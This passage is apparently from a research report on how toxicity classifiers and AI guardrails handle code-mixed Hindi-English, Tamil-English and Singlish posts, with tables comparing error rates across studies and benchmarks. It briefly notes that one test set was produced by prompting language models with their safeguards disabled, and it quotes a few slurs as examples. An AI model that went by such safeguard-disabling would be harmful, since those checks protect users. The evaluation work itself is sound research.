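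Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released for public competitions. Jigsaw's own scorer, Perspective API, is better known and was developed with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. It launched in 2017 and later handled 500 million requests a day, SalesTechStar reported. It is still in service in early December 2026, but Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will close after December 31 and that users will get no direct help moving to another tool. Many researchers have used Perspective as a measurement tool, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats its closure as a loss of research infrastructure. Chebolu and colleagues tested only Detoxify, which anyone can keep running on their own computers.

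### How one tool makes both errors

Chebolu and colleagues grouped posts from two Hinglish collections by the kind of language in them and counted how often each source flagged them. They counted a post as flagged by Detoxify or the Indic model if any score reached 0.5, and by the rule list if any rule matched.

| Share of posts flagged | Abusive, with English profanity | Abusive, with a romanized slur | Abusive, with a violent threat | Harmless, with slang or quoted abuse |
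|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 62.8% |
| Indic model | 48.8% | 12.6% | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Rule list | 5.6% | 54.4% | 100% | 5.5% |

Detoxify caught nearly all the abuse that used English profanity but missed 93% of the abuse that used romanized slurs. It also wrongly flagged about 125 of the 199 harmless posts in the last column. Both kinds of error probably occur because Detoxify reacts strongly to rude English words, whatever the writer's purpose, and hardly at all to rude Hindi ones. It could flag a man who jokingly calls his friend a bastard in English but miss a stranger who abuses the same friend in Hindi.

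The false positives are consistent with the errors predicted for quotation and for teasing between friends. But the study groups slang and quotation together in its 199 posts and gives no separate rate for each. It also has no matching posts written entirely in English, so it cannot show whether mixing languages made false positives more common. The rate may also be too high, because the researchers call this group "false alarms" in one place, and if they chose posts that some system had already flagged, Detoxify would probably flag them too.

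Detoxify flagged harmless posts in general at a much lower rate. The two collections hold about 15,100 abusive posts and 9,400 harmless ones, and 92% of Detoxify's flags were correct. If that figure covers both collections together, Detoxify flagged at most about 1,300 of the harmless posts, or 14%. That maximum assumes it caught every abusive post. Its false alarms were therefore concentrated in posts with slang or quoted abuse, and were much less common in posts that simply mixed languages.

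Of the posts with English profanity that Detoxify flagged, 96% were abusive. A platform is unlikely to see the same precision, because the collections contain so little harmless swearing. Suppose a forum for young people has 100 abusive posts with English profanity for every 100 harmless posts with slang or quoted abuse. At the rates in the table, Detoxify would flag about 98 of the abusive posts and 63 of the harmless ones, so 61% of its flags would be correct.

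The rule list's 100% detection rate for violent threats is also doubtful. The rules match threatening expressions, so if the researchers used similar expressions to identify the threats, the rules would miss few, if any. One of the paper's examples of a violent threat also has a rule score of zero, which seems inconsistent with that rate.

### Adjusting trust to the post

The proposed remedy, ToxGate, is a model that can give each source more weight in some posts than in others. It works in five steps:

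1. A language model called an encoder turns the post into a long list of numbers, *h*, which represents its content.
2. For each source *s*, a small trained layer turns the source's scores into another list of the same length, *u*ₛ.
3. A second layer looks at *h* and *u*ₛ together and produces a gate, *g*ₛ, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1.
4. ToxGate multiplies each source's list by its gate, position by position, and adds the results to *h*.
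5. A simple classifier turns the total into a probability that the post is abusive.

The gate is *g*ₛ = σ(*W*ₛ[*h*; *u*ₛ] + *b*ₛ). The square brackets join the two lists end to end, the model learns the numbers in *W*ₛ and *b*ₛ during training, and σ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1. The combined representation is *h* + Σ *g*ₛ ⊙ *u*ₛ, where ⊙ means multiplication position by position and the sum runs over the three sources. If a source's list has 0.8 in some position, a gate of 0.9 adds 0.72 to the post's representation there, while a gate of 0.1 adds 0.08. In principle, the model could learn to rely on Detoxify for an English insult and ignore it for a quotation.

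Chebolu and colleagues trained ToxGate on three collections of Indian posts with four encoders. On held-out posts from the same collection, its mean macro-F1 was 0.9134, compared with 0.9094 for the encoders alone. The gain was larger when they trained on one Hinglish collection and tested on the other, where the mean rose from 0.565 to 0.632. More than half of that improvement came from one of the eight combinations, which rose from 0.527 to 0.813. The other seven improved by an average of 0.035.

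ToxGate did not help on romanized Hindi, where Detoxify had missed the most abuse. It scored 0.768, compared with 0.770 for the plain encoders. Simpler ways of combining the three sources scored between 0.712 and 0.761, so adding outside scores tended to make the models worse on this text, and gating mainly limited the decline. This is unsurprising, because reducing the weight of a bad source does not help detect a slur that all three sources miss.

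There is also little sign that the gates learned when to rely on Detoxify. In the four example posts printed in the paper, every gate averages between 0.46 and 0.50, whether the post contains a threat or a harmless quotation. An average can hide differences between positions in the list, but Chebolu and colleagues warn against reading the gates as explanations. They also found that shuffling Detoxify's scores among the test posts lowered ToxGate's macro-F1 by 0.027, while shuffling the Indic model's or the rule list's scores made almost no difference.

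One of the four examples shows that ToxGate can misjudge a quotation even when the outside tools give the post low scores. The writer tells someone, in Hindi, *Tumhari jiji ne hi khud bola tha mai kamini hu*, roughly "Your own sister said, 'I'm a mean woman.'" The annotators labelled the post harmless. Detoxify gave it 0.00, presumably because the insult is in Hindi, and the other two sources also gave low scores. ToxGate nevertheless put the probability of abuse at 0.52. Its encoder, which was trained on Hinglish posts, probably raised the score.

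### The case for more data

The simplest explanation for the missed slurs is that the models have seen too little Hindi-English abuse, and an early experiment strongly supports it. *Mind Your Language* (Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) found that a hate speech classifier that was 90% accurate on English tweets was only 57% accurate on Hinglish ones. The researchers' own model, trained first on English tweets and then on Hinglish, reached 87%. Its accuracy also depended on the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It was 59% accurate with ready-made vectors and 82% accurate with vectors of the same type trained on the English and Hinglish tweets. The English classifier may have done badly on Hinglish partly because the researchers replaced Hindi words with English ones from a dictionary, which left broken sentences.

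Training on posts in a single language can also help. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024), in *Improving code-mixed hate detection by native sample mixing*, added separate Hindi and English posts to a training set of mixed tweets. The best model's F1 on the hateful class rose from 0.52 to 0.63. Adding 200 posts in each language raised one model's F1 from 0.54 to 0.62, and adding up to 1,400 in each brought almost no further gain. With no mixed tweets in training, the best model reached 0.60 from Hindi posts alone and 0.54 from English posts alone. The Hindi posts were in Devanagari, while most of the mixed tweets were in Latin letters, so this model had learned something besides spelling. Results varied greatly, though, and another model trained on the same Hindi posts scored 0.13.

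After the addition, several models recognised an accusation that contained no slur, which translates as "You guys were the ones who orchestrated the blasts in Pakistan". The models had therefore learned more from the extra data than a list of bad words. The overall scores are still modest. Of the 686 test tweets, 249 were labelled "hate", so a program that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of 0.53. Before the addition, the best model scored only 0.54.

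When mixed text is common in the training data, a system can perform almost as well on it as on text in one language. *MUTEX* (Arshad, Saleem and Hussain, 2026) describes such a system for Urdu, which is very close to Hindi in everyday speech. Its data consist of 14,342 items from social media, news outlets and YouTube, in which annotators marked the toxic words. Between 35% and 40% of the posts mixed Urdu with English. The system scored only 1.4 points lower in F1 on mixed text than on pure Urdu, and 2.0 points lower on romanized Urdu than on the standard script, though another passage of the paper gives these gaps as 1.6 and 3.2 points. Of the errors analyzed, 18% involved toxic phrases that crossed between the languages, while 28% depended on context, such as sarcasm.

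MUTEX suggests that language mixing need not be a large handicap in itself. But its overall F1 was only 60%, and the gap between mixed text and pure Urdu was small partly because it also performed poorly on pure Urdu. Its task was to find toxic words, and the F1 does not show how often it flagged a swear word in a friendly message.

### Where the first Hindi-English data came from

More data can help only with the kinds of talk that researchers collect. Bohra, Vijay and colleagues built the collection described in *A Dataset of Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text for Hate Speech Detection* (2018) by searching Twitter for hashtags and keywords about politics, public protests and riots, which they expected to turn up hate speech. From 112,718 tweets they kept 4,575 that mixed Hindi and English, and two annotators labelled each one as hate speech or normal speech. Bansal and colleagues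 searched this collection for patterns of switching, and Mazumder and colleagues also used it.

Mathur, Sawhney and colleagues (2018) gathered 3,189 Hinglish tweets for *Did you offend me?* through viral hashtags and the accounts of politicians, film stars, athletes and news channels. Annotators labelled 65% of the tweets abusive or hateful. Kumar, Reganti and colleagues (2018) collected about 18,000 tweets and 21,000 Facebook comments for *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data*, mainly from political and news pages and from hashtags on disputes such as a ban on beef.

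All three collections are weighted towards public arguments, where a rude word is much more likely to be an attack than it is in a chat between friends. A model trained on them has little chance to learn that rude words can be friendly. Kumar and colleagues wrote that people use abusive language in banter to strengthen relationships, and that annotators should not label such posts aggressive. But pages run by political parties are unlikely to contain much banter between friends.

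If the errors come from a lack of data, the best explanation for the false positives is that researchers have collected too little friendly swearing as well as too little Hindi. Models trained on more of each would then make fewer mistakes of both kinds. This is plausible for posts whose wording shows that the writer is joking. More examples would not help a model distinguish two posts with the same words, one from a friend and one from a stranger.

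### What more data leaves unexplained

Detoxify's results on English words suggest how it would perform with better coverage of Hindi. It was trained on a great deal of English profanity and caught 98.5% of the abuse that used it, but it also flagged most of the harmless posts with slang or quoted abuse. If developers trained it on as many Hindi slurs, it would probably miss far fewer insults but also start flagging people who quote those slurs or use them among friends. Some of these people now avoid being flagged because Detoxify doesn't recognise the slurs. It scored the post about the sister zero, for example, and a version that recognised the Hindi insult might well have flagged it.

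The Indic model's results are also hard to reconcile with the data explanation. Its developers trained it on abuse in Indian languages, yet it caught only 12.6% of the abusive posts with romanized slurs and flagged 44.7% of the harmless ones with slang or quoted abuse. A hand-written rule list caught more than four times as many of the slurs. The model may have missed slurs because the spellings in its training data differed from those in the test posts. That would still be a problem of coverage, but it would not explain the false alarms as easily.

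Models trained on one collection of Hinglish posts also did poorly on another. Without the outside scores, encoders trained and tested on BullyExplain, one of the two collections, had an average macro-F1 of 0.82. When Chebolu and colleagues trained the same encoders on the other collection, which is nearly three times as large, and tested them on BullyExplain, the average fell to 0.51. Differences in topic and spelling may account for part of the fall, and more varied data could reduce it. But annotators for the two collections may also have drawn the line between rude and abusive in different places, in which case no amount of text from one collection would teach a model the other's standard.

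The early datasets give good reason to doubt their labels. Bohra and colleagues present two invented sentences as examples of hate speech. In one, the writer hates a manager and wants to kill him. In the other, the writer wants whoever raped Nirbhaya (the press's name for the victim of a 2012 gang rape in Delhi) to be hanged. The first is a threat and the second is a call for harsh punishment, but neither attacks anyone for their religion, caste or another protected characteristic. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98, after studying the same 50 labelled examples. This shows that they applied the same standard, but anyone who takes the labels to mean hate speech in the usual sense would be misled.

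Vocabulary also predicted these labels poorly. Bohra and colleagues drew up a list of 177 hate words from the tweets in their dataset, and a classifier that used only this list was 64.2% accurate. Labeling every tweet normal would have been 63.7% accurate.

Some of the apparent failures in Mazumder and colleagues' study were also disagreements about labels. In one tweet, the writer says that Indians forget everything and asks what happened about demonetisation, the government's sudden withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016. The dataset labels the tweet as hate, but many of the linguists who reviewed it preferred to call it criticism. Two of five models classified it as hate before the researchers added Hindi and English posts, and none did afterwards. This change counts against the models' F1 scores, although the linguists might consider it an improvement.

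Annotators can also label abusive posts as harmless. Kumar and colleagues told annotators to mark a post as non-aggressive if they did not understand it. If a classifier correctly recognised abuse in such a post, the result would be counted as a false positive. In Mathur and colleagues' data, neither the annotators nor the classifier flagged a tweet telling someone to run away, followed by an altered word for a religious minority. The researchers later decided that the tweet was hateful. Until someone recognised the word, the classifier's miss would have counted as correct.

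Missing training data is therefore a good explanation for the romanized slurs Detoxify did not catch, but a much weaker one for the harmless posts it flagged. The Hinglish studies cannot show how much of the remaining error comes from mixing languages, because the posts they compare also differ in topic, tone and choice of insult. Isolating the effect would require versions of the same message with and without language mixing, both given the same label.

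## The same posts in English and in Tamil-English, run through one moderation system

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, made the comparison that the Hinglish studies lacked. They gave one moderation system the same posts in English and in a Tamil-English mix, with the same label on both versions. The topic, target and insult were meant to stay the same. On the mixed versions, the system wrongly flagged more harmless posts and sent more than twice as many posts to human reviewers, but it let fewer hateful posts through.

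### Two thresholds and three outcomes

The English posts came from HateBenchSet, a collection of texts about 34 groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted six language models to write the texts, often with the models' safeguards disabled. Three of the researchers then labelled 3,641 texts hateful and 4,197 harmless.

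To make the mixed versions, Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues adapted a procedure from Yang and Chai's *CodeMixBench* (2025). A language model is given a sentence in two languages and replaces randomly chosen words or phrases where the two versions line up grammatically. The researchers also made a version of each post entirely in Tamil. They inspected 500 pairs by hand. In total, they discarded about a quarter of the generated posts because the meaning had changed, the text was garbled or the label no longer fitted. That left 3,017 test posts, each in three versions.

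The classifier was mBERT, which they fine-tuned on English posts from the same collection. Two thresholds turned its score for each post into an action:

- below 0.031, the system allowed the post;
- above 0.80, it flagged the post;
- in between, it sent the post to a human reviewer.

The researchers chose these thresholds on 738 other English posts. They looked for the pair that sent the fewest posts to review while allowing at most 5% of the hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. They kept the thresholds fixed for all three versions, as a platform would if it tuned its system on English and applied it to everyone.

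| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged, per 1,000 harmless | 69 | 104 | 60 |
| Hateful posts wrongly allowed, per 1,000 hateful | 40 | 11 | 9 |
| Posts sent to review, per 1,000 of all posts | 138 | 297 | 637 |
| Posts treated differently from their English version, per 1,000 of all posts | – | 265 | 557 |

About 27% of the posts (95% confidence interval 25% to 28%) got a different outcome in Tamil-English than in English. All three changes between English and Tamil-English were statistically significant in a test that compared the two versions of each post.

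The system made the fewest errors of both kinds on the Tamil posts, but it automatically decided only 36% of them, compared with 86% of the English ones, so it had far fewer chances to be wrong. The small drop in false flags from English to Tamil was not significant. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues attribute the Tamil result to a general lack of Tamil in the classifier. In mixed posts, by contrast, the classifier recognised enough English to reach a confident decision, and the decision was more often wrong for harmless posts.

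### Why the errors were cautious ones

The paper also reports how often each English outcome changed to each of the others. Those rates make it possible to estimate how many posts received each outcome in Tamil-English. The estimates for hateful posts are less certain and could be off by 20 or 30.

| Per 1,000 posts of each kind | Allowed | Reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in English | 767 | 164 | 69 |
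| Harmless, in Tamil-English | 499 | 397 | 104 |
| Hateful, in English | 40 | 111 | 849 |
| Hateful, in Tamil-English | 11 | 191 | 798 |

Mixing Tamil with English changed the outcome for about 34% of the harmless posts and 18% of the hateful ones. Most of the affected harmless posts moved from "allow" to "review". Very few went from "allow" to "flag", and most of the new false flags were posts the system had already sent to review in English. False flags rose from 69 to 104 overall, as the system flagged 58 harmless posts that it had not flagged in English and stopped flagging 23 that it had.

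In the hateful rows, the classifier flagged fewer posts automatically, about 80% instead of 85%, so it did not get better at recognising hate. Fewer hateful posts were allowed only because the system sent almost every post with an uncertain score to a reviewer, whether or not the post was hateful. With a lower threshold of 0.031, a hateful post whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.40 goes to review, and so does a harmless post whose score rises from 0.01 to 0.10.

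A platform with different thresholds would have reached a different conclusion from the same scores. With no reviewers and a rule of flagging only posts that scored above 0.80, it would have missed about 15% of the hateful posts in English and 20% in Tamil-English. It would also have wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless English posts and 10% of the harmless Tamil-English ones. Both error rates would have been higher for the code-switched posts, as they are in the invented Hindi-English example at the start. If the platform had instead removed everything scoring 0.031 or more, it would have removed 23% of the harmless English posts and half of the harmless Tamil-English ones.

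The upper threshold was also somewhat arbitrary, because the search covered only values from 0.80 to 0.995 and selected the lowest. At 0.80, the system flagged 7.3% of the harmless posts used for tuning, well below the 10% limit. A lower threshold might therefore have met both limits with fewer reviews, but it would also have flagged more harmless posts in every version.

One of the paper's examples suggests why harmless posts scored higher. The English post "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" became *Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa*, "there is no problem at all in being a Muslim". The system sent the English version to review and flagged the Tamil-English one. A classifier trained on English can recognise only *Muslim* and *problem*, because *illa*, which negates *problem*, is Tamil. Every text in HateBenchSet concerns some group, and classifiers already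 tend to treat group names as signs of hate. If random replacement often leaves the group's name in English and puts the reassurance into Tamil, it will make friendly posts look hostile. Swearing could have the same effect, since Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, some of it in praise. The explanation fits this example, but nobody has tested it on the whole set.

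### A second detector

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues repeated the experiment with two classifiers that they did not fine-tune on these posts. MetaHateBERT, a hate speech classifier, wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless posts in English and 43.6% of the same posts in Tamil-English. It treated 61% of all posts differently in the two versions. Its review rate barely changed, from 46% to 44%, so it flagged more posts in Tamil-English rather than holding more for review. The share of hateful posts it allowed fell from 4.5% to 1.4%.

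The other classifier, HateBERT, sent every post to review in both versions. Its decisions were consistent but useless, because they didn't distinguish one post from another. This is a reason not to judge a system by how rarely its decisions change.

The two classifiers that made any decisions therefore showed an effect in the same direction, but its size varied enormously. The experiment is weak evidence about how a platform's current system would behave, because mBERT dates from 2018 and the researchers did not test a recent language model, which would probably understand more of the Tamil.

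### Sending disagreements to a reviewer

The researchers also tried a simple remedy in which the system scores both the mixed post and its English version. If both scores lead to the same action, the system takes that action. Otherwise, it sends the post to a person. They compared this with a rule that scores only the mixed post and sends it to a person whenever the classifier is less than 96.5% sure of its answer.

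| Tamil-English posts | Harmless flagged, per 1,000 harmless | Hateful allowed, per 1,000 hateful | Reviewed, per 1,000 of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 104 | 11 | 297 |
| Review if the two versions disagree | 46 | 3 | 355 |
| Review if the classifier is unsure | 32 | 16 | 417 |

Comparing the two versions of each post removed more than half of the false flags and required 58 extra reviews per 1,000 posts. The 46 false flags that remained were on harmless posts that the system flagged in both languages, so no rule based on disagreement between the versions can find them.

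In the experiment, the English version of each post was the original, so it was always correct. A platform would have only the mixed post and would need to translate it. A mistranslation could create a false disagreement between the two versions, or make both look harmless when the post is abusive. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not build the translation step or measure its cost. A platform with a reliable translation could also use that version alone. In this experiment, using only the English version would have reduced reviews from 355 to 138 per 1,000 posts, but increased mistakes of both kinds.

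The delay falls on people who mix languages, mostly those who have done nothing wrong. About half the test posts were hateful, but most posts on an ordinary platform are harmless. Among harmless posts, the estimated review rate was 16% in English, 40% in Tamil-English, and 46% in Tamil-English with the disagreement rule. These rates apply to posts about religion, ethnicity and similar subjects, and a message about dinner would probably score much lower.

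Many Tamil speakers would be affected. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil chatbot, reports that 45% of visitors' messages in the first two days of its public preview were in "Tanglish", romanized Tamil often mixed with English. If someone wrote 45% of their harmless posts on such subjects in Tanglish and the rest in English, the disagreement rule would hold about 30 in 100 of those posts for review, compared with 16 for someone who wrote only in English. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not measure the effect on groups of users.

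Human review is also a weaker safeguard for Tamil speakers than it may seem. Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, surveyed 147 frequent social media users in India and Sri Lanka and interviewed 17 people, including moderators and company staff. Most of the large American companies they spoke to applied the same rules to all languages and did not choose reviewers for their knowledge of Tamil. Software sometimes translated a post into English before the reviewer saw it, without indicating the original language. Even companies that employed Tamil speakers did not always give them the Tamil posts. A reviewer who sees only a faulty translation may repeat the classifier's mistake, leaving the writer with the same result after a longer wait.

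The users in that study complained of both kinds of error. About 57% said a platform had removed something they posted, and 82% were concerned about hate speech. A Tamil journalist said platforms left up posts calling the journalist a prostitute, then removed the journalist's screenshots of them. These are users' own accounts from a small sample, but they give reason to doubt that Tamil speakers face only over-caution in practice.

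### Whether a switch leaves the meaning unchanged

The experiment relies on a post meaning the same thing after the switch. Most of the linguists discussed earlier would reject that as a general rule. For Gumperz's listeners, changing only the order of the languages turned the father's words on the train from an appeal into a warning. *Modeling Topics and Sociolinguistic Variation in Code-Switched Discourse* draws on later accounts in which switches help speakers share feelings, adapt to an audience and hold a story together. The posts in the experiment had no speaker, audience or story, and a program selected the switches at random, so they served none of these purposes.

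Random mixing also lacks patterns found in real mixing, such as the slightly higher share of English that Bontempo found in positive Tamil-English comments. Letting language models choose when to switch does not necessarily make the mixing more realistic. In *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, Korean students practising English used Korean in 7.2% of their utterances, most often for things specific to Korean culture, such as foods and holidays. Language models playing the students switched in over 70% of utterances, and for different purposes.

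The paper's examples show that the rewriting sometimes changed what a post said. "People with mental health problems are a great source of entertainment" is clearly mockery. The mixed version, *mental health issues irukkura makkal fun-ah irukkum*, means roughly "people who have mental health issues are fun", which could pass for a clumsy compliment, but it kept the label "hate". The mixed version of "Asians are cunning and lie a lot" leaves out the lying. The researchers shortened some examples for print, so the full versions may have been closer to the originals. Another mixed post, *Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous*, puts the adjective after the noun, which is not normal in English or Tamil.

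Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, criticise Yang and Chai's procedure for relying on word replacement and lacking human evaluation. They asked native speakers of languages other than Tamil to rate machine-made mixtures of their language and English. The raters found sentences more natural when their own language supplied the grammar, but models answered questions better when English did. If the same is true of Tamil, a test made of English sentences with Tamil words inserted would be easier for models than real Tamil-English. Some of the printed examples have Tamil grammar, though, so the grammar of the test posts seems to vary.

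The objection is much more serious for some posts than for others. When switching languages signals a joke or a quotation, a label carried over from the original post may be wrong. But "there is no problem at all in being a Muslim" is not hateful in any tone of voice. The paired design works well for plain statements like this, which can be judged without knowing the speaker. It tests posts where mixing languages is only the writer's normal style, and the results show that the change of language is enough to cause errors.

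It is harder to say how many of the changed outcomes are due to mixing, because a language model rewrote every post and rewriting alone can alter a score. The study did not include a version reworded in English. If an English paraphrase had changed the outcome for 10% of posts, for example, mixing would account for considerably less than 27%.

### Training on artificial mixtures

Developers also use artificial mixtures to train classifiers. Salaam, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2022), in *Offensive Content Detection Via Synthetic Code-Switched Text*, tested whether this works for English mixed with French, Spanish and German. Their program found noun phrases in English social media posts, machine-translated them and put the translations back into the posts. One result begins "We cannot continue calling *nosotros las feminists*", where the translation of "ourselves feminists" fits neither English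 nor Spanish.

For testing, the researchers paid bilingual people to make two kinds of mixed text. For SWAP, workers translated only the abusive words, and for REWRITE, they reworded the whole post as a mixture. Other workers rated how natural the sentences sounded, and the researchers sent the poorly rated ones back for rewriting. The table gives F1 on the REWRITE posts for a multilingual model trained on different sets of data, and for a simple list of offensive words.

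| | English-French | English-Spanish | English-German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Model trained on synthetic posts | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Model trained on SWAP posts | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Model trained on both | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Salaam and colleagues point out that synthetic posts were sometimes better training data than human-made ones, as in Spanish and German. But there were 9,926 synthetic posts for each language pair and fewer than 1,700 human-made SWAP posts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how useful one synthetic post is relative to one human-made post. The word list also beat every version of the model in French and Spanish.

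The human-made posts have problems too. One worker turned "This little fake ass meeting" into *this little fake culo meeting*. In the English phrase, *ass* only intensifies *fake*, but *culo* means a backside in Spanish and isn't used as an intensifier. Another example, labelled English-French, contains Spanish. Paying bilingual people to insert a second language doesn't give them a reason to switch, so their sentences can be almost as artificial as a program's.

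In *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer*, Niederreiter and Gromann (2025) tested how well models could mark each offensive word in German rap lyrics, mixed-language text that people had written for their own purposes. A model trained on separate German and English sentences reached an F1 of 82.7%, and one trained on German alone reached 72.4%. A third, trained on German-English posts from Salaam and colleagues' human-made collection, reached only 59.2%.

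This result supports the earlier finding that monolingual Hindi and English posts can help a model recognise abuse in Hinglish. It is weaker evidence against artificial mixtures, because the third model had only 250 training sentences and the best one had 1,810. The test also had only 131 passages of lyrics and covered only explicit words. The best model recognised new compounds such as *Bitchbart* ("bitch beard"), which suggests that it could generalise beyond familiar spellings. But the annotators marked swear words whether or not the words attacked anyone, so a high score, as with MUTEX, shows only that a model can find profanity.

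*A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed-language data, reports that synthetic text can improve language models but varies in quality. It remains unclear whether artificial switching helps more than ordinary ways of varying training data. Test sentences need to meet a higher standard than training sentences, because a model can learn something useful from clumsy sentences, but clumsy wording in a test may cause some of the model's errors.

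### Real Tamil-English comments

An earlier study, *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (Chan, Nguyen and Joshi, 2024), used comments that people had posted and found the opposite error. It tested how well GPT-3.5 identified hatred of LGBTQIA+ people in four sets of texts. The model's F1 was 0.80 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.60 in Italian and 0.36 in Tamil-English YouTube comments. It caught 91% of the hateful English texts but 50% of the hateful Tamil-English comments.

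The gap in F1 exaggerates the difference in performance, because only 10.8% of the Tamil-English comments were hateful, compared with 48.6% of the English texts. If the Tamil-English comments had contained the same proportion of hate as the English texts, the same error rates would have given them an F1 of nearly 0.6. The published scores also imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless English texts but no more than about a quarter of the harmless Tamil-English ones. In this study, the model flagged Tamil-English less readily and missed much more of the hate.

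Several differences could explain why the paired experiment found the reverse. Chan and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer, so doubtful comments could not go to review, and their texts in the two languages covered different topics. The most important difference may be the insults. In the machine-made posts, the group's name often stayed in English. But one YouTube commenter asked someone, *Hey nee 9 taane*, meaning "Aren't you trans?", where "9" is slang for a transgender person. GPT-3.5 translated it as "you are a 9 out of 10" and classified it as harmless. Replacing some words in an English sentence will rarely produce an insult like this, because it has no English original.

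GPT-3.5 missed more abuse when it first translated the comments into English, catching only 29% of the hateful ones. It mistranslated a threat to beat someone with a slipper as a sentence about a person called Serpala. Fine-tuning on labelled Tamil-English comments raised F1 to 0.54, almost entirely by reducing false alarms, and the model still missed about half of the hateful comments. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models may interpret these expressions correctly. But the disagreement rule would depend on translating this kind of comment, so it could fail in the same way.

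Researchers could keep the advantages of pairing by starting with natural code-switched text and translating it into English. Heredia, Labaka and colleagues (2025) did this with Spanish-English sentences in *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text*, in order to train models to produce mixed text. The same method could supply pairs for testing moderation, with every switch made by someone who had a reason for it. Tamil speakers could label each original comment in the context of its conversation, and a separate group could label a careful English translation. If the two labels agreed but the classifier's decision changed, the change would be an error caused by the language. Differing labels would mean that either the translation had failed or the switch had carried part of the meaning.

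## Singlish: commercial guardrails, and a classifier built by Singapore's government

Singlish is the informal English of Singapore. It mixes English with words and grammar from the country's other official languages, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, and from southern Chinese languages such as Hokkien. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) quotes a forum comment about "the lao uncles who are drinking there for a few hours liao". *Lao* comes from the Chinese word for "old", and *liao* is a particle meaning "already". The same comment contains *chionging*, which adds the English ending *-ing* to a Chinese verb meaning "to rush".

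Foo and Khoo call Singlish a creole, while some linguists treat it as a variety of English. Either way, many of its borrowed words are now ordinary vocabulary, so a writer who uses *liao* is not necessarily switching languages. But many Singaporeans do switch between Singlish and standard English, often choosing Singlish to sound friendly or informal. Singlish also has insults that outsiders would miss, such as *ceca*, a slur for Indian nationals that comes from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India.

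Singapore's government has long discouraged Singlish. Its Speak Good English Movement, which began in 2000, urges Singaporeans to use grammatical English that foreigners can understand. Since 1979, another campaign has encouraged Chinese Singaporeans to speak Mandarin instead of languages such as Hokkien, the source of many Singlish swear words. Singlish is still common in conversation and online, and many Singaporeans see it as part of their national identity. The government's technology agency, GovTech, now builds software to moderate Singlish content.

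### How RabakBench was built

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a test of guardrails on Singaporean text (*rabak* is Singlish for "extreme"). The team, from GovTech and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, started with comments from local web forums and rewrote some as requests to a chatbot. They used language models to write other texts that would expose errors in five existing guardrails, so the benchmark is harder for those five than for other guardrails. This produced 1,341 Singlish texts.

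Each text could belong to any of six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. A text in at least one category counts as unsafe. Hiring people who know Singlish to label everything would have been expensive, so the researchers looked for language models that could replace them. Six human experts and six models labelled the same 50 examples. The researchers then compared them with a procedure called the Alt-Test:

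1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each example, measure how closely that expert's labels match those of the other five, and how closely the model's labels match them.
3. Count a win for the model if its match is at least as close as the expert's, so that ties go to the model.
4. Repeat this for every expert and average the model's share of wins: ρ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₆) / 6.

A model that matched the other experts at least as well as the first expert did on 40 of the 50 examples would have ρ₁ = 0.8. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best. These three labelled all 1,341 texts, and their majority answer became the gold label. The models agreed well with the experts' consensus (kappas between 0.68 and 0.72). But 50 examples spread over six categories can include very few jokes, quotations or friendly insults, and the test shows only that the models resemble these six experts.

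Finally, GPT-4o mini translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and each translation kept the label of its Singlish original. Language experts who rated a sample out of 5 gave the Chinese translations an average of 3.8, the Malay ones 4.1 and the Tamil ones only 2.5. If a translation loses the insult, a guardrail's correct decision not to flag it counts as a false negative. *LionGuard 2*, which describes GovTech's own classifier, reports that adding GPT-4o mini's Malay and Tamil translations to Singlish training data cut F1 on RabakBench's Tamil texts from 50.9% to 23.1%. The builders suspected that the translations had lost toxicity or got the context wrong.

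### Thirteen guardrails

Chua and colleagues tested five commercial services and eight models that anyone can download. They used a threshold of 0.5 for systems that returned a score.

| Guardrail | Average F1 over the four languages |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 69.5% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 63.6% |
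| PolyGuard 0.5B | 51.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 51.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 47.3% |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 45.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 31.7% |
| Perspective API | 28.4% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 21.5% |

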